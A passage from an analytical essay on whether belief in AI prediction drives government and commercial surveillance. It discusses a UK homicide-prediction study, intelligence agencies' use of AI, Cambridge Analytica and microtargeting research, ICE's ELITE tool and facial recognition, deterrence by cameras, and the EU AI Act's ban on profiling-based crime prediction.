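The project appears to have ended with the probation study discussed earlier, in which complex models barely beat logistic regression. The ministry's report on that study, published in December 2025, does not name the project, but the research questions and the Manchester police force are the same. Only about 24,000 of the 274,811 people studied had local police data. Including other serious violence gave Setchi and colleagues many more cases, since England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year but more than 4,600 convictions for homicide or similarly serious violence.

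Of the three explanations, better performance fits this project best, because the ministry compared new models with its current tool and a simple method before using them. It fits the ministry researchers' later recommendations less well. They had found no significant benefit from local police data, but they proposed further work on such data and new research using health and education records. They also encouraged police forces to consider building their own predictors, with safeguards. These recommendations could reflect faith that prediction will eventually work with enough data. They are also a normal scientific response to a small sample, and Setchi and colleagues say they had too little police data to test many of their hypotheses.

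Statewatch takes the phrase "future operationalisation" in the documents as a sign that the ministry meant to use the tool. Research on risk scores is usually meant to improve them, so this doesn't contradict the ministry's claim that the study itself affected nobody. The existing system scores more than 1,300 people a day in prisons and on probation, according to Statewatch, and the government planned to replace it in 2026. That system affects far more people than the murder project did, and Statewatch cites the government's own finding that the system's predictions were more accurate for white offenders than for Black offenders.

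Some campaigners doubt that evidence guides the British government's decisions about AI at all. Privacy International (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the government keeps pushing to deploy AI despite its past failures with large IT projects. But IT projects can fail because of cost or software, so these failures don't show that ministers ignore evidence about predictive accuracy.

### What outsiders can know about intelligence agencies

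Intelligence agencies may be the heaviest users of surveillance, and their motives are the hardest to study. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, from November 2026, has to rely on leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements. It concludes that agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of huge quantities of data, and that the software can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and pick out targets.

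These hedges are appropriate because a contract for data storage shows that an agency has money and data, but not what it does with them. Britain, for example, allocated an extra £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology, which may include AI. The former heads of the CIA and MI6 have said that their agencies use AI to summarise material and find key information. Neither task requires believing that AI can predict what a person will do.

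Horsley (2026), an inspector with access to classified files, reviewed New Zealand's two intelligence agencies in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* and found that neither relied on AI outputs to make decisions. They used AI for tasks such as sorting large datasets for a person to analyse, and Horsley's impression was that staff understood the need to check the results. This is the best available evidence about trust in AI inside an intelligence agency, and it doesn't suggest that staff trust AI blindly. However, it comes from two cautious agencies in a small country, and the public version leaves out the technical details. Sorting can also matter a great deal if nobody looks at the material the software ranks lowest.

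### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known commercial case is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy whose own staff had doubts about what it sold. The company advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, and in 2016 its chief executive said it could predict the personality of every adult in the country. It had obtained Facebook data on as many as 87 million users, collected through a personality-quiz app that most of them had never used.

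The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the company's computers and reported to Parliament in October 2020. It thought the claim of 5,000 data points may have been an exaggeration, and found that the company mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The company's models had some success with the people whose data was used to build them but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff were sceptical about the models and worried about the gap between what the company told outsiders and what it could do.

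That is good evidence of overselling but weaker evidence that clients bought the service because they believed the pitch, since the company also offered ordinary campaign work such as polling and placing adverts. It closed in 2018 because of the scandal over how it got its data, not because a client had tested its predictions.

Later research suggests that targeting can have a small effect even when advertisers know little about each person. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, found that adverts matched to people's personalities, inferred from their Facebook likes, led to up to 50 percent more purchases. Even matched adverts rarely led to a sale, though. In the experiment on purchases, about 3.1 million people saw the adverts and 390 bought something, or roughly 1 in 8,000. Other researchers objected that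 Facebook's software had chosen which users saw which advert, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, found that choosing the best political message for each type of person could beat other strategies by 70 percent or more. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues studied, and using more than one fact about each person brought no further gain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had chatbots argue with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the arguments to the individual shifted opinions by less than one percentage point more, while how developers had trained and instructed the models mattered much more.

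If one fact about a voter works as well as many, a campaign has little reason to collect thousands unless it believes more data brings more influence. Commercial data collection therefore fits the idea that belief in prediction drives surveillance better than the Border Patrol programme does. But companies also keep personal data to measure sales, to prevent fraud and to sell it to others, none of which requires inferring anyone's personality.

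### Surveillance that needs no forecast

Much surveillance is aimed at finding people whom the authorities have already identified, and for that officials only need a record of the person's address. The Intercept (2025) reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used wire-transfer records to track down immigrants. The New Republic reports that a federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that the US tax authority had broken the law by sharing taxpayers' data with the Department of Homeland Security.

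ICE also has a Palantir tool called ELITE that maps possible deportation targets and gives each address a confidence score. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes an officer who testified that ICE chose a raid site using a lead from ELITE, but who didn't know what data the lead came from. The score estimates where someone is now, which is much easier than predicting a decision because people usually sleep at home. But an officer who doesn't know what the score is based on may still trust it too much.

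Laperruque's strongest example of misplaced trust concerns facial recognition. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, says ICE officials told his committee that an apparent match in their app is "definitive", and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. If his account is right, ICE has made automation bias official policy. But such a rule is also convenient for an agency under pressure to detain people. A Chicago police training slide that read "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence" suggests that such trust can be selective. Someone who simply believed in the software would also accept its results when they cleared a suspect.

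Surveillance can also work by deterring people who know that someone is watching. Suppose a smuggler gains G from a successful trip and loses L if caught, and thinks the chance of being caught is q. The trip is worth making only if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

which means that q must be below G ÷ (G + L). With a gain of $5,000 and a loss equivalent to $45,000, the limit is 10 percent. A smuggler who thinks the cameras catch 15 percent of trips will stay at home even if they really catch 2 percent. Here an exaggerated belief in prediction does help the surveillance to work, but it is the belief of the person being watched. The agency can know the true figure and benefit from keeping it secret.

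Cameras seem to deter some crime. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of studies and found about 13 percent less crime in areas with cameras than in comparison areas. The effect was clearest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Surveillance can also deter lawful behaviour. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about a fifth after the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

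Deterrence explains only part of the Border Patrol's programme. An Arizona sheriff told Tau and Burke that working with the agency lets his deputies put some "deterrence behind, 'Don't come here'". But a camera hidden in a traffic barrel can't deter a driver who doesn't know such cameras exist. The agency's secrecy suggests that it cares more about catching people, or avoiding legal challenges, than about deterrence.

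### The European ban

The EU's AI Act bans using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling that person or on their personality traits. The Act's preamble gives examples of such characteristics, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The ban took effect in February 2025, so the later postponement of the Act's duties for high-risk systems didn't delay it.

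The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The ban doesn't cover software that helps a person assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link them to it. Tools that estimate the risk of reoffending from more than a profile are classed as high-risk rather than banned. Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban because they aren't about a particular person. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and its preamble exempts customs tools that predict where drugs are likely to be, for instance from known trafficking routes. A European agency with a system like the Border Patrol's might argue that it was looking for drugs in vehicles, not predicting who would become a criminal.

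Statewatch (2025) published research showing that police in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain still use predictive systems despite what it calls an "apparent ban". Civil society groups argue that such tools violate the Act, according to eucrim, a European criminal-law journal. Whether they do depends largely on how courts interpret "solely", and on whether an officer who approves nearly every score has made a real assessment.

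The main reason for the ban, given in its preamble, is that people should be presumed innocent and judged on their actual behaviour. That reason would apply even if AI were accurate. Even if 90 of every 100 people a system flagged went on to commit a serious crime, none of the 100 would have done so when they were flagged. The 10 who never would couldn't prove it, because nobody can prove what they will do in the future. The other 90 could still change their minds, or might have done so if someone had offered help. And if the forecast depends on where people were born, they can't do anything to improve it.

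The law already restricts people because of what they might do, but a judge who refuses bail starts with evidence of a crime, and a doctor who quarantines a patient starts with evidence of an infection. The ban leaves room for action on evidence of that kind. If police find messages in which a man plans a killing, they can act on what he has written and done without a profile of him. Still, doing nothing would be hard to defend if a forecast of a murder were accurate enough.
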